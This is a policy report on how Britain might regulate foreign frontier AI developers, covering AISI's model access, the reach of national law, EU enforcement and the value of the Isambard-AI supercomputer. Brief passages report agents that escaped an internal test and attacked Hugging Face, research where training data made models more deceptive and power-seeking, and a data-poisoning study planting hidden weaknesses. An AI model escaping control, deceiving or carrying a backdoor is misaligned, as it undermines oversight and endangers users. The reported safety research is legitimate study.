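AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, but it can't compel a company to share a model. In the autumn of 2026, it temporarily lost some of its access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that the White House had asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

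Britain then held negotiations, which included a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King in Scotland and discussions at the United Nations in New York. The Trump administration reversed its request after 17 days. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported the reversal on 12 October, the same day that Narayan's statement described the government's work "to retain access".

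The access may not last. The Trump administration had not published its framework for reviewing new models, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that it was still unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

British officials have a worry similar to Reynolds's. They fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a regulator, according to a *Guardian* report that Constantin relays. Reynolds opposed legally requiring independent testing before release. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

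AISI learns how companies develop their models by working closely with them, and it might be hard to get the same explanations by law. An engineer who now talks freely to AISI might say much less if the answers could lead to a fine. The problem could be smaller if AISI stayed a research institute and a new regulator demanded access and imposed penalties. Britain already divides aviation safety this way, with the Air Accidents Investigation Branch working out why a plane crashed and the Civil Aviation Authority enforcing safety rules. But companies would want to know what AISI passed on to the new AI regulator, and it would have to pass on evidence of serious danger.

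The events of September weaken the officials' case, because Britain lost access even though it had not passed a law. They also support the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's point that voluntary cooperation guarantees nothing. Such cooperation is most likely to fail when a developer has something to hide or its own government objects. A legal duty would give a company a reason to refuse an informal request from Washington, but it would help much less against a formal American order.

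The companies' goodwill can also affect public budgets. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give a new British AI biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, which is three times AISI's regular yearly budget. The credits are useful for a research laboratory, but a regulator should pay for its own testing or charge every developer a fixed fee. Otherwise a company could reduce the regulator's capacity by withdrawing a gift.

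### How much public compute regulation needs

Enforcing a disclosure law like California's takes almost no public computing power. Independent testing takes more, but most of the testing for closed models can run on the developers' machines.

As an upper estimate, a regulator that ran all 80,000 attempts in the example itself would need about 500 H100 chips running all year. This assumes that every attempt used its full 100 million tokens on the 400-billion-parameter model. Nvidia rates an H100 at roughly 4 petaFLOPS in the low-precision arithmetic used to describe the AIRR, so 500 would provide about 2 AI exaFLOPS. That is about a tenth of the AIRR's 21 exaFLOPS in 2025 and about half a per cent of the 420 planned for 2030.

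Research on better tests and safeguards would add to this, as would longer tasks. A regulator would also need spare capacity for emergencies, since it might have only days to examine a model before the weights became public. Even several thousand chips would be a small part of the planned AIRR. A national research programme needs much more because it has far more users, who train models and run experiments and simulations of their own.

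The regulator could rent chips for most tests, but the largest cloud companies have frontier developers as customers or, in Google's case, develop frontier models themselves. Tests that involve state secrets or unreleased weights should run on machines the government controls. A guaranteed share of an existing public supercomputer would be enough for these tests, and AISI already has such a share. A government without a public supercomputer could buy the regulator a small secure cluster for a fraction of what a national research system costs.

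## Can a country regulate developers based abroad?

Parliament decides what companies may sell in Britain, so it can set rules for OpenAI and its rivals, which sell their models to British customers. But Britain can't stop a training run in Texas, and its inspectors have no right to enter a data centre there. Even a regulator with good staff and enough chips still has to get answers from companies in California.

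### What a national law can reach

Under international law, a state may legislate about conduct abroad that affects people at home, but its officials can enforce those laws only on its own territory unless another state lets them act there. Courts also generally refuse to collect fines imposed by another country. A law on foreign developers therefore works best against companies that have offices, bank accounts or paying customers in the country.

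The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Article 54 requires most developers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, who must keep the technical documents and respond to the Commission's AI Office. Britain would start with more leverage than most countries because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, although its parent company is based in California.

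A condition of sale can also cover what happened before the sale. American drug inspectors visit factories in India and China, and the United States can block imports from a factory that refuses inspection. A country could similarly admit a model only if the developer had let outsiders test it and could show that it kept the weights secure. This is weaker than requiring a licence to train, because it gives the country no control over models that the developer never sells there, including those the developer uses only for its own research. It also does little about open-weight models whose makers have no business in the country.

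A country can most easily regulate the developers' customers. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) sets out the advantages of this approach for "deployer states", which use AI but don't build it. These states can punish a company at home without foreign help. The firms that build products on AI models are also many and varied, so they are less likely than a few giants to lobby together for lenient enforcement. Firms that obey the rules want their competitors to obey them too, and they benefit if someone vets the models they buy.

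The clause that the British government added to its cybersecurity bill reaches developers through their customers. The United Arab Emirates does something similar. According to Schwab and colleagues, its central bank's 2026 guidance requires outside experts to review the cybersecurity of financial firms' AI suppliers every year. A bank that ignores the guidance risks losing its licence. But this approach may give customers duties they can't fulfil. A hospital, for example, can't retrain a model that fails a test. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that British law "does not target those who actually create and shape the systems".

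### Fines, bans and purchasing rules

A fine leaves the product on sale, so users lose nothing at first. Whether the company pays depends on the staff and business it has in the country. In October 2025 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 under the Online Safety Act. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in an American court, and it refused to pay because it had no British business to protect. OpenAI or Google would find it much harder to ignore a British court, because both have staff and large customers in Britain. The main burdens on the country are legal fees and diplomatic trouble, since the American government may retaliate on its companies' behalf.

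A market ban puts more pressure on the developer, but it also hurts the country's own users. Officials can order app stores, cloud companies and internet providers to stop supplying a model. Determined users can get around this with software that disguises their location, while hospitals and banks would obey and lose a tool they depend on. The more a country relies on a model, the less believable a threat to ban it becomes. A ban is therefore most useful before a new model has spread, which is also when a testing requirement would apply.

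A government needs no new power over developers to set purchasing rules, because it can already choose what it buys. Schwab and colleagues describe Japan's 2026 guideline for government use of generative AI, which requires suppliers to complete check sheets and systems to be verified before release and again after a major model update. The rules bind only companies that sell to the Japanese government. A government that uses such rules has fewer suppliers to choose from and may get new models later. It could also be tempted to use safety rules to favour domestic firms, but none of the rules that Schwab and colleagues found did so.

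### Reynolds and Byrne

On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC why he opposed a British law on frontier AI. According to Constantin, his main worry was that Britain would legislate and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". He thought that legally requiring independent testing before release would be counter-productive, and that no single country could pass such a law alone. He said that much of the AI race was competition between the United States and China. He thought that having rules but no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules.

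Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He had taken a similar position in October, when his committee questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. "We cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control," he said in the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

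Reynolds and Byrne disagree less about the law than they seem to. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's November report accepts that most developers of the best models are in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. If Reynolds meant that one government can't legislate, he is wrong, since California has done so. His better point is about how the companies would react, and Byrne's reply doesn't address it.

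"Access" can mean British customers' ability to buy a model, or AISI's chance to examine it before release with its safeguards switched off. Developers would lose revenue if they stopped selling in Britain, but they grant AISI access as a favour and can withdraw it without losing anything. A law that annoyed developers without compelling them to submit their models could therefore reduce AISI's access while every model stayed on sale. A law that made testing a condition of sale would give developers a commercial reason to cooperate.

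### What companies did in Europe

The EU is the best place to test Reynolds's prediction, because companies have complained about its rules for years. An op-ed from the FII Institute (2026), a Saudi-backed foundation, blames those rules for many delays. It cites a survey of more than 1,000 technology firms in which nearly 60 per cent of developers in the EU and Britain reported delayed launches, and a third had removed features to comply. Sixty per cent reported late access to frontier models. Firms that dislike regulation had a reason to report problems, and the AI Act doesn't govern sales in Britain, so it can't explain all of the British delays.

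The op-ed also reports that the largest open-source provider, evidently Meta, held back releases in the EU in 2024 and 2025 because of regulatory risk. The decision is one of four well-known cases.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Unavailable in Italy for about four weeks | Privacy |
| Google's Bard chatbot, 2023 | Arrived almost four months after its British and American launch | Privacy |
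| Apple Intelligence, 2024 | Reached iPhones about five months after its American launch | Competition rules for large platforms |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images, 2024–25 | Meta's licence barred people and companies based in the EU from using them directly | Meta cited unpredictable regulation |

In the first case, Italy's privacy regulator forced OpenAI to interrupt its service, which OpenAI restored after adding privacy notices and age checks. Google, Apple and Meta held back their own products. None of the four cases involved the AI Act's safety duties on frontier models, which took effect only in August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's Code of Practice that summer instead of leaving the EU market.

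The record supports a milder version of Reynolds's warning, in which a law makes some models arrive late. Even a delay could matter for cyber defence. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every five months, defenders in a country that gets each model four months late will have AI that can handle tasks only about 57 per cent as long as attackers' AI can. A law could reduce this risk by giving the regulator a fixed deadline and letting security agencies use a model before its public release.

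Britain is also a smaller market than the EU, so a company would lose less by leaving it. But declining to regulate doesn't guarantee access, because the American government can cut off foreign users whatever their own countries' laws require.

### The Brussels effect

Some EU rules have changed products all over the world. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in 2012. It happens when a company finds it cheaper to follow the EU's rules everywhere than to run a separate version of its business for Europe. If the effect holds for AI, a country could benefit from the EU's safety rules without passing its own. An expert who reviewed Switzerland's entry for Schwab and colleagues attributed the lack of Swiss rules to reliance on the AI Act's reach beyond the EU.

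Schwab and colleagues set out both sides of the dispute. Christoph (2026) argues that AI rules will spread less easily than the EU's data protection law did. To obey that law, companies rebuilt the systems that stored and processed personal data, and afterwards had no economic reason to keep a weaker set for other countries. With AI, a company can sell the same model everywhere and write risk assessments and disclosures only for its European customers. These documents add little to the cost of building the model.

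Iradukunda (2025) takes the opposite view, because the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself. Training a different model for each market would be very expensive, so the Code becomes the worldwide minimum for the companies that sign it. Christoph agrees only about frontier models, and only if the EU specifies its requirements early enough to affect how developers build them.

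Which of them is right depends on the duty. A company can easily limit incident reports and published safety plans to one market. Protection against theft is harder to limit because weights stolen in California are the same weights the company uses in Europe. Filters that block dangerous requests fall in between, since a company can run the same model with different filters in each country. Required tests before release produce results that are useful everywhere, but the company can still launch elsewhere while European officials read them.

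A calculation shows when a developer would follow a rule worldwide and when it would leave the market instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer makes a yearly profit of $3 billion in the EU and $600 million in Britain. A new safety measure would cost it $800 million a year if it applied the measure to the one model it sells everywhere, or $1 billion if it trained and maintained a separate version for the market with the rule. The developer would choose whichever option costs least, counting the profit it would lose by leaving.

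| Yearly cost to the developer | EU acts alone | Britain acts alone | Britain copies an EU rule already in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the market | $3bn | $0.6bn | $0.6bn |
| Apply the measure everywhere | $0.8bn | $0.8bn | About $0 |
| Maintain a separate version | $1bn | $1bn | $1bn |
| Cheapest choice | Apply everywhere | Leave | Keep selling the same model |

If the duty were only paperwork costing $20 million in each market, the developer would comply in both places and change nothing elsewhere. The danger for Britain lies in requiring an expensive change to the model that no larger market requires. A British law that required the same tests and safeguards as the EU would add little cost, so companies would have little reason to withhold their models. The table omits other considerations: a company might leave at a loss to discourage other countries from passing similar laws, or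 stay at a loss to keep a competitor from taking its customers.

### What twenty jurisdictions have done

Schwab and colleagues published their study of middle powers' AI rules in August 2026. The five researchers examined the EU and nineteen countries, including Britain, Japan, Kenya and Peru. Between 8 June and 30 July, they searched the official texts for rules on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded each rule's wording and legal force, and noted when a complete search found no rule. Outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction.

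They found 382 provisions in 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. Of these provisions, 85 (22 per cent) were in binding law. The EU had 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil had 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions had none. Britain had 12, all in the Online Safety Act and the Crime and Policing Act, and none put a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

The gap is widest for evaluation, where only 6 of the 136 provisions were binding. South Korea is at least a partial exception to the conclusion that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, because Schwab and colleagues also list Article 30 of its 2025 Framework Act as binding and as applying to the company that built the model. South Korea is also the only country in the study that legislated binding duties on general-purpose models on its own initiative.

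These figures describe legal texts, which can differ from practice. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's "guidance" to mean "obey", so Japan may have more influence than its lack of binding provisions suggests. The study also leaves out defence and national security, and it counts a minor duty the same as a major one. Still, the study shows that few governments have tried what Reynolds warned against, so there is little evidence from outside the EU about how developers would respond.

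### Leicht's case against trying

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks middle powers should stop trying to control American developers through domestic law. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he says the idea of using these countries to influence American development was "somewhat flawed" from the start and is now close to untenable. He cites the AI Act's delays, its unpopularity, and the danger that its rules won't suit new models because the technology moves faster than the Commission.

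According to Schwab and colleagues, Leicht also argues that the American government treats control over its AI industry as a strategic necessity, so it won't accept limits from abroad. He adds that earlier technology rules could spread across borders while few senior politicians were paying attention, but AI is now too prominent for that. He also thinks countries without a frontier developer are losing bargaining power, as AI disrupts their economies while most of the profits go elsewhere. He would rather these countries governed how people use AI.

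Schwab and colleagues answer that most of these countries have already done so. The great majority of the provisions they found concern areas such as government purchasing, online platforms and banks' use of AI. They regard this as a deliberate choice rather than a failed attempt to regulate developers. They also think governments can close some gaps on their own, for example by giving their testing institutes the power to act on their findings.

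Much of Leicht's argument still holds despite this answer, since rules on use don't control what a developer trains. But a national law can be worthwhile without changing American development. If a British law only gave AISI a copy of every incident report and a few weeks with each new model, OpenAI might train exactly the same models as before, but British hospitals would still be better prepared for them. Leicht's objection is therefore much stronger against laws meant to slow the frontier than against laws meant to inform the government.

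### Enforcement in Brussels and in California

By December 2026, the Commission had been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months, and a contested case usually takes much longer. It can already demand documents, and Schwab and colleagues report that it has hired METR to help assess the risk of losing control of a model. They also cite a warning that the AI Office has too few resources for its job, which could leave developers to decide in practice how to apply the Code. The 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to extend the Code to companies that haven't signed it, and no official technical standard for general-purpose models exists yet. Against a company that hasn't signed, such as Meta, the Commission would therefore have to argue from the general wording of the Act.

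A fine on a large American developer would also have political consequences. In December 2025 the Commission fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million under a different law, the Digital Services Act, two years after opening the case. Later that month the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed that law, from entering the country. The EU has enough economic weight to withstand such disputes, but Britain would find one harder to withstand, particularly while AISI depends on American goodwill.

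California is in a much stronger position in its November 2026 suit against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so a Californian court can order it to hand over documents, question its engineers under oath and change how it works, and OpenAI can't end the case by withdrawing a product. The suit concerns agents that escaped during an internal test, and a condition on sales in Britain would be hard to apply to such a test.

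Foreign governments can gain a little of this power through liability law. Californian courts won't collect a British fine, but they will generally enforce a foreign judgment that awards compensation to a victim. If Parliament made developers liable for harm their models cause, an injured British company could win damages in London and collect them in San Francisco. The company would still have to prove that the model caused the harm.

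### Acting together

In the invented example, the developer would give up $600 million a year in British profit to avoid an $800 million safety measure. If a second country of the same size had the same rule, the developer would have $1.2 billion a year in profit at stake and would do better to comply. One set of tests could also serve both countries, which would lower the cost of complying.

Even Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, suggests that regulation across much of the world could matter if it slowed the spread of AI and reduced developers' revenue. He also sees some leverage in the supply chain for chips, where the Dutch company ASML makes essential machinery. Withholding that machinery might be against Dutch and European economic interests, and he calls it a "desperation move". He would prefer that allied democracies cooperate to build their own frontier models. This proposal, which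 he makes in an interview with Reed, would cost about $500 billion over four years, far more than a law.

Joint rules need a shared definition of the models they cover, which existing laws lack. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP falls in the EU's systemic-risk class but outside Korea's, which starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and has two further conditions. Most of the other countries that Schwab and colleagues studied define the technology in words, so they have no numerical threshold to align. It may be easier to begin with purchasing, since several governments could demand the same evidence from suppliers without agreeing on a statute. Countries could also send their incident records to the EU's AI Office, which has the power to act on them.

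International agreements have so far required very little of developers. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and promised outside testing "where appropriate". A company could therefore skip a test it considered inappropriate and still keep its promise. The Call also has no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China didn't sign.

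Byrne's committee is collecting evidence on how Britain could use its G20 presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027. Countries that joined the convention could agree on what to require before a model is sold in their markets. To control training, they would need the United States or China to enforce the convention at home, because almost all frontier training happens in those two countries.

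## What does publicly funded computing power buy?

Britain has little control over how American companies train their models, but it can decide who uses Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that cost the government £225 million. Isambard-AI is the largest machine in the AI Research Resource (AIRR). It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which combines an ordinary processor with a graphics processor (GPU) similar to the H100. More than 4,000 people used it for about 1,000 projects in its first year, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*.

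### Who runs it and who may use it

The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS), part of the University of Bristol, built Isambard-AI with Nvidia and the American computer maker HPE, and now runs it. The university's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* dates the final design to early 2024 and the first ordinary users of the full system to August 2025. London Economics, the consultants who evaluated the AIRR for the government, called this speed "remarkable" (quoted in Salmon, 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*).

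According to BriCS's *Applying for Access*, outside bodies grant and extend computing time, and the centre cannot do so itself. The main body is UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, which ranks applications by quality and checks them against government priorities. A successful project gets a set number of GPU hours, each meaning the use of one chip for one hour, and a deadline for using them. Its researchers log in remotely and queue their jobs, and the system starts each job when enough chips are free.

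Projects can get computing time in four main ways. BriCS's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* describes the first three, and the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* describes the fourth. The last column gives the largest training run that the maximum award could support if each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Route | Who can apply | GPU hours | Time limit | Largest training run |
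|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, companies and other UK organisations | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | 1.4 × 10²² FLOP |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK organisations | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | 2.9 × 10²² FLOP |
| AI Open Access | Projects in priority fields such as medicine, materials and fusion | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Sovereign AI Unit | Start-ups that the Unit supports | Up to 1 million | – | 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

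Users pay nothing, but the Gateway route gives them no money, so they have to fund salaries from other sources. The UK government requires AIRR projects to take place in Britain and aim to benefit it. Awards must also comply with subsidy law, since free computing time is worth money to a company.

About three-quarters of Isambard-AI's computing time goes to academic research and the rest to companies, mostly small ones. The machine runs at more than 90 per cent of capacity, and BriCS keeps the remainder free to prevent long queues, according to Olson (2026), in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* Every call for projects has been oversubscribed, and for some projects applicants have asked for ten times the available time.

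A free service nearly always attracts more requests than a paid one, so the shortage of computing time doesn't prove that Britain needs a bigger machine. Charging would show how much users value that time, but it would also favour those with money. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs BriCS, told Olson that a fee would push out some socially valuable projects.

### The distance from the frontier

A GH200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the arithmetic that developers commonly use for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a realistic figure is about 40 per cent of that. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the whole machine performs:

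5,448 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 = 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP a day

A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, would take about 53 days. Training GPT-4, which Belfield estimates required twice as much computation, would take three and a half months. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the Californian and New York laws, would take about a year and a half.

Britain could train a model above the EU's threshold on Isambard-AI, but the run would take 53 days, and nobody else could use the machine during that time. It would use 6.9 million GPU hours. The UK government offered up to 8 million in total to all the projects in its 2026 Open Access call, so Britain would have to give up most of a national research programme to train the model.

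Isambard-AI supplied nearly all of the AIRR's capacity in 2025, so after the planned twentyfold expansion the network would have roughly the capacity of twenty Isambard-AIs, or 109,000 of that machine's chips. Olson reports that Anthropic has access to more than 220,000 Nvidia chips in one SpaceX data centre in Tennessee. The table treats all these chips as equally fast.

| Computing power | FLOP a day | Time for 10²⁵ | Time for 10²⁶ | Time for 10²⁷ |
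|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 1.9 × 10²³ | 53 days | 1.5 years | 14.5 years |
| AIRR after a twentyfold expansion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 days | 27 days | 9 months |
| Anthropic's chips in Tennessee | 7.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 days | 13 days | 4.3 months |

The row for the expanded AIRR overstates its relative computing power. The AIRR will have several sites and more than one kind of chip, and the chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, so it would be hard to train a single model on the whole network. The Tennessee site also provides only part of the computing power Anthropic uses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 300 times as much computing power as Isambard-AI at the end of 2025.

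Developers seldom publish how much compute they used to train their newest models, so the size of a frontier training run in 2026 is uncertain. As a rough guide, the 100,000-chip cluster that Woodward and Rogoyski priced could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, which would take Isambard-AI five years.

The gap will probably grow. If the cost of a frontier model's final training run keeps rising 3.5-fold a year, it will increase twentyfold in about two and a half years, while the AIRR is taking five years to grow by the same factor. The compute used in those runs grows faster than their cost because chips improve.

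A country that accepts being a few years behind needs much less computing power. If algorithms keep improving at the rate Woodward and Rogoyski describe, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take only 10²⁵ in a little over two years. Isambard-AI could then train it in 53 days instead of a year and a half. Shearer and Davies, in *Code Dependency*, recommend a similar strategy for Britain, which would be a "fast follower" that waits to see which innovations are valuable and then finds a cheap way to reproduce them.

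### What a machine of this size can do

Most research needs far less computing power than a frontier training run. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes ten projects. The university chose them from about 1,000, so they are probably better than average, but they give a good idea of the range.

In the smallest project, David Topping's team at the University of Manchester retrained an Nvidia weather model to map British air pollution at a resolution of 2 to 3 kilometres. This took two days on eight chips, or 384 GPU hours. Forecasts that used to take days now take seconds or minutes. Another project used 50,000 GPU hours to build more than 600 financial forecasting models, which beat general-purpose forecasting models on financial data. In Bristol, Dima Damen's group has used 180,000 GPU hours to train models on how people perform everyday tasks, partly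 in the hope that the models could prompt someone with dementia who forgets the next step.

Language models take more computing power. UK-LLM, a project at University College London, has used over half a million GPU hours to build models from scratch for Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish. Commercial developers have little reason to do this well, because so few customers speak those languages. At the rate in the table of access routes, half a million GPU hours provide about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. That is a fourteenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, but enough to train a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens.

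Safety research also benefits. Geodesic Research, working with the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested whether a model behaves worse if its training data is full of stories about dangerous AI. The team trained models from scratch, adding invented news, research articles and fiction that portrayed AI positively or negatively. Negative portrayals made the models more likely to deceive and seek power, while positive ones made them less likely to do so. Replacing just 0.1 per cent of the data with positive examples had a strong effect. OpenAI has since used Geodesic's data in its own experiments.

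A second study, by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden weakness in models across a wide range of sizes. Researchers had assumed that larger models would require proportionally more.

Neither experiment would have been possible on a finished commercial model, because the researchers had to control what went into pre-training. So the testing access that a law could require would not have replaced the computing time. A frontier developer could have done both studies on its own machines, and Anthropic took part in the second, but outside researchers can choose questions that are awkward for the companies. They still have to work on models much smaller than the newest ones, and an effect in a small model may not appear in a large one. AISI also uses its share of the AIRR for testing, though by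 the earlier estimate this takes only a small part of a national system.

Start-ups have used Isambard-AI for more ambitious models. Prima Mente, which works on diagnosing Alzheimer's from a blood test, received a million GPU hours through the Sovereign AI Unit. The university describes its new model, Pleiades 2, as having 100 billion parameters and training on 80 trillion tokens. If every parameter is used for every token, the formula C = 6ND (compute = 6 × parameters × tokens) gives 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about 33 times what a million GPU hours provide, and would take the whole of Isambard-AI more than eight months. The gap may be because the model uses only about 3 per cent of its parameters for each token, or because much of the training took place elsewhere.

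### Is it good value?

On 30 November 2026, Salmon reported a central estimate of £6 in benefits for every £1 of public spending on AI compute. The estimate comes from a report that the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published alongside the London Economics evaluation. Isambard-AI had been fully open for little more than a year by then, so the estimate probably depends heavily on future benefits, such as those from drugs that still have to pass trials.

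The return on the next machine can also differ from the average return. If UKRI ranks projects well, the best ones already have time on Isambard-AI, and a second machine would serve weaker ones. That machine might instead allow some large projects that can't fit on the first. A treasury deciding whether to spend another £750 million needs to know which effect is bigger, and the £6 figure doesn't show that.

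The evaluation covers the set-up and early operation of Isambard-AI and Dawn, the AIRR's first machine in Cambridge. London Economics counted 414 projects from 43 universities. About two-fifths of all users told the consultants that access had led to new innovations, products or services, and the vast majority thought the benefits were worth the time it took to get access. Olson cites a separate survey from May 2026, in which 87 per cent of Isambard-AI's users were doing work they couldn't have done without free access.

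Those results are encouraging, but they come from people who received free computing power and may want more. A survey of users also can't show what the unsuccessful applicants did instead. Some may have rented chips or found a way to do the same work with fewer. UKRI ranks the applications and has to turn many away, so someone could compare the projects that narrowly won computing power with those that narrowly missed out. That would be much better evidence than a survey of the winners. The surveys also don't show whether the start-ups will stay in Britain once they succeed, or whether public compute has made the AI market more competitive.

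Forecasts of demand are weaker still. Salmon reports that the consultancy Technopolis puts current British demand at 33 to 40 billion H100 hours a year, rising to 1.1 trillion by 2031. But 33 billion hours would keep nearly 4 million H100s running all year, more than twice what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Technopolis also estimates that national facilities meet around 15 per cent of demand, which would be about 5 billion hours, but Isambard-AI can supply only 48 million. Something is wrong with the units or the method, so these totals are not a sound basis for deciding how many chips to buy.

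The more modest findings from Technopolis are easier to believe. Almost half of the users it surveyed use local or private clusters, and industry uses commercial clouds heavily. National facilities account for just under a third of academic use. So without the AIRR, most British AI work would continue, but many university projects would have to shrink or stop.

### Who captures the value?

Even a large return can go mainly to companies that didn't need public help. Davies and Vipra (2025) examine this problem in *Computing Commons*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies how data and AI affect society. They interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts in Britain, the United States, the EU, Canada and India.

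When a government buys chips, some of the benefit goes to the suppliers. Nvidia dominates the market, and its chips depend on its own software, CUDA, so researchers who write programs for one Nvidia machine have a reason to want another. Governments often rely on the same suppliers to train their staff. Davies and Vipra's interviewees said that a government weakens its bargaining position if it insists on hardware specifically for AI, because fewer companies can supply it.

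Users can profit too, since a company may train a model on a public machine and keep all the profit. The Sovereign AI Unit's first round included an equity investment in one company, Callosum, and computing time for six others, including Prima Mente and Cosine. Cosine is training a language model that it plans to offer to banks, phone companies and weapons manufacturers. The public may still gain through taxes, jobs and a domestic supplier, but those gains are less certain than a share in the company.

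Shearer and Davies would attach conditions to the use of public infrastructure. A company might have to give the state an ownership stake, share its private data or publish its model. But some conditions would defeat the purpose. A hospital's patient records can't become common property, and a start-up that has to publish its only product may struggle to find investors. Davies and Vipra would rather have research published openly and commercial use allowed later, and they warn that strict conditions could deter useful work.

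Their other main criticism is weak strategy. British researchers have had to argue for each new national machine from scratch because there was no long-term plan. Some interviewees think ARCHER2, the national supercomputer in Edinburgh, was the "wrong bet" for AI because it has no GPUs. Governments also buy hardware without having enough people who know how to connect and program it. Davies and Vipra make twelve recommendations in four groups.

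| Problem | Remedies |
|---|---|
| Companies capture the value | Protect decisions from lobbying; use purchasing to bring in new suppliers; attach conditions to access; give smaller users technical help; regulate market power |
| Weak strategy | Coordinate national and local projects; plan hardware and skills together; plan for energy and water |
| Hardware goes out of date | Set ten-year budgets and goals but keep delivery flexible; build software that works on different machines |
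| Environmental damage | Review how AI affects demand for data centres; require commitments from suppliers and users |

Britain has begun to follow some of this advice. The upgrade at Cambridge gave AIRR users chips from Nvidia's rival AMD for the first time. The UK government's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026) presents this as a way to diversify the technology the country relies on. Using AMD chips may improve Britain's bargaining position with Nvidia, but it does much less to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers in general, because AMD is also American and, like Nvidia, relies on TSMC in Taiwan to make its most advanced chips.

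Davies and Vipra don't think public compute can fix concentration in the AI industry by itself, so they also recommend regulating market power. They suggest that regulators could make dominant firms give others fair access to technologies such as CUDA and stop cloud companies from competing with their own customers. Without such rules, a larger public budget may only increase sales for the companies that already dominate.

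### Would cloud credits be cheaper?

Instead of building a supercomputer, a government could give researchers credits to rent chips from Amazon, Microsoft, Google or a smaller provider. India has moved in this direction, replacing a plan for one large public cluster with subsidies.

Credits would let researchers start at once, without waiting for a building and a power supply. Researchers could choose the chips that suit their work and move to newer ones later, so the government wouldn't have to guess which hardware will be useful in six years. Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world supercomputer rankings in one year, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. The cloud company also bears the cost when chips stand idle. Credits can easily serve many users, because most researchers and start-ups mainly need small groups of GPUs, according to Davies and Vipra.

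Which option costs less depends largely on how busy the public machine is. If Isambard-AI lasted six years, and staff, electricity and repairs added £20 million a year to the £225 million, the total would be £345 million. The lifespan and running costs here are invented. At 90 per cent use, the machine would supply 258 million GPU hours at about £1.34 each, and at 45 per cent the cost per hour would double to about £2.68.

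If a cloud company charged £2 an hour for a similar chip, owning Isambard-AI would be cheaper than renting as long as the machine was busy more than 60 per cent of the time. At £1.50 an hour, it would have to be busy more than 80 per cent of the time, which it currently is. But cloud prices for a given chip usually fall as it ages, so a machine that is cheaper than the cloud in its first year may not be in its fifth. The government could also negotiate a discount on a large cloud order.

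There are arguments against credits besides price. Davies and Vipra warn that vouchers can end up subsidising the companies that already dominate the market, and give the government less control over the infrastructure and how people use it. Some projects also involve data that the public would not want on a foreign company's servers. Prima Mente uses NHS patient data, and a team at King's College London is training a system to help pathologists recognise cancer. Both chose Isambard-AI partly for that reason. A contract could require a commercial cloud provider to keep the data in Britain, but an American provider might still have to answer to American courts.

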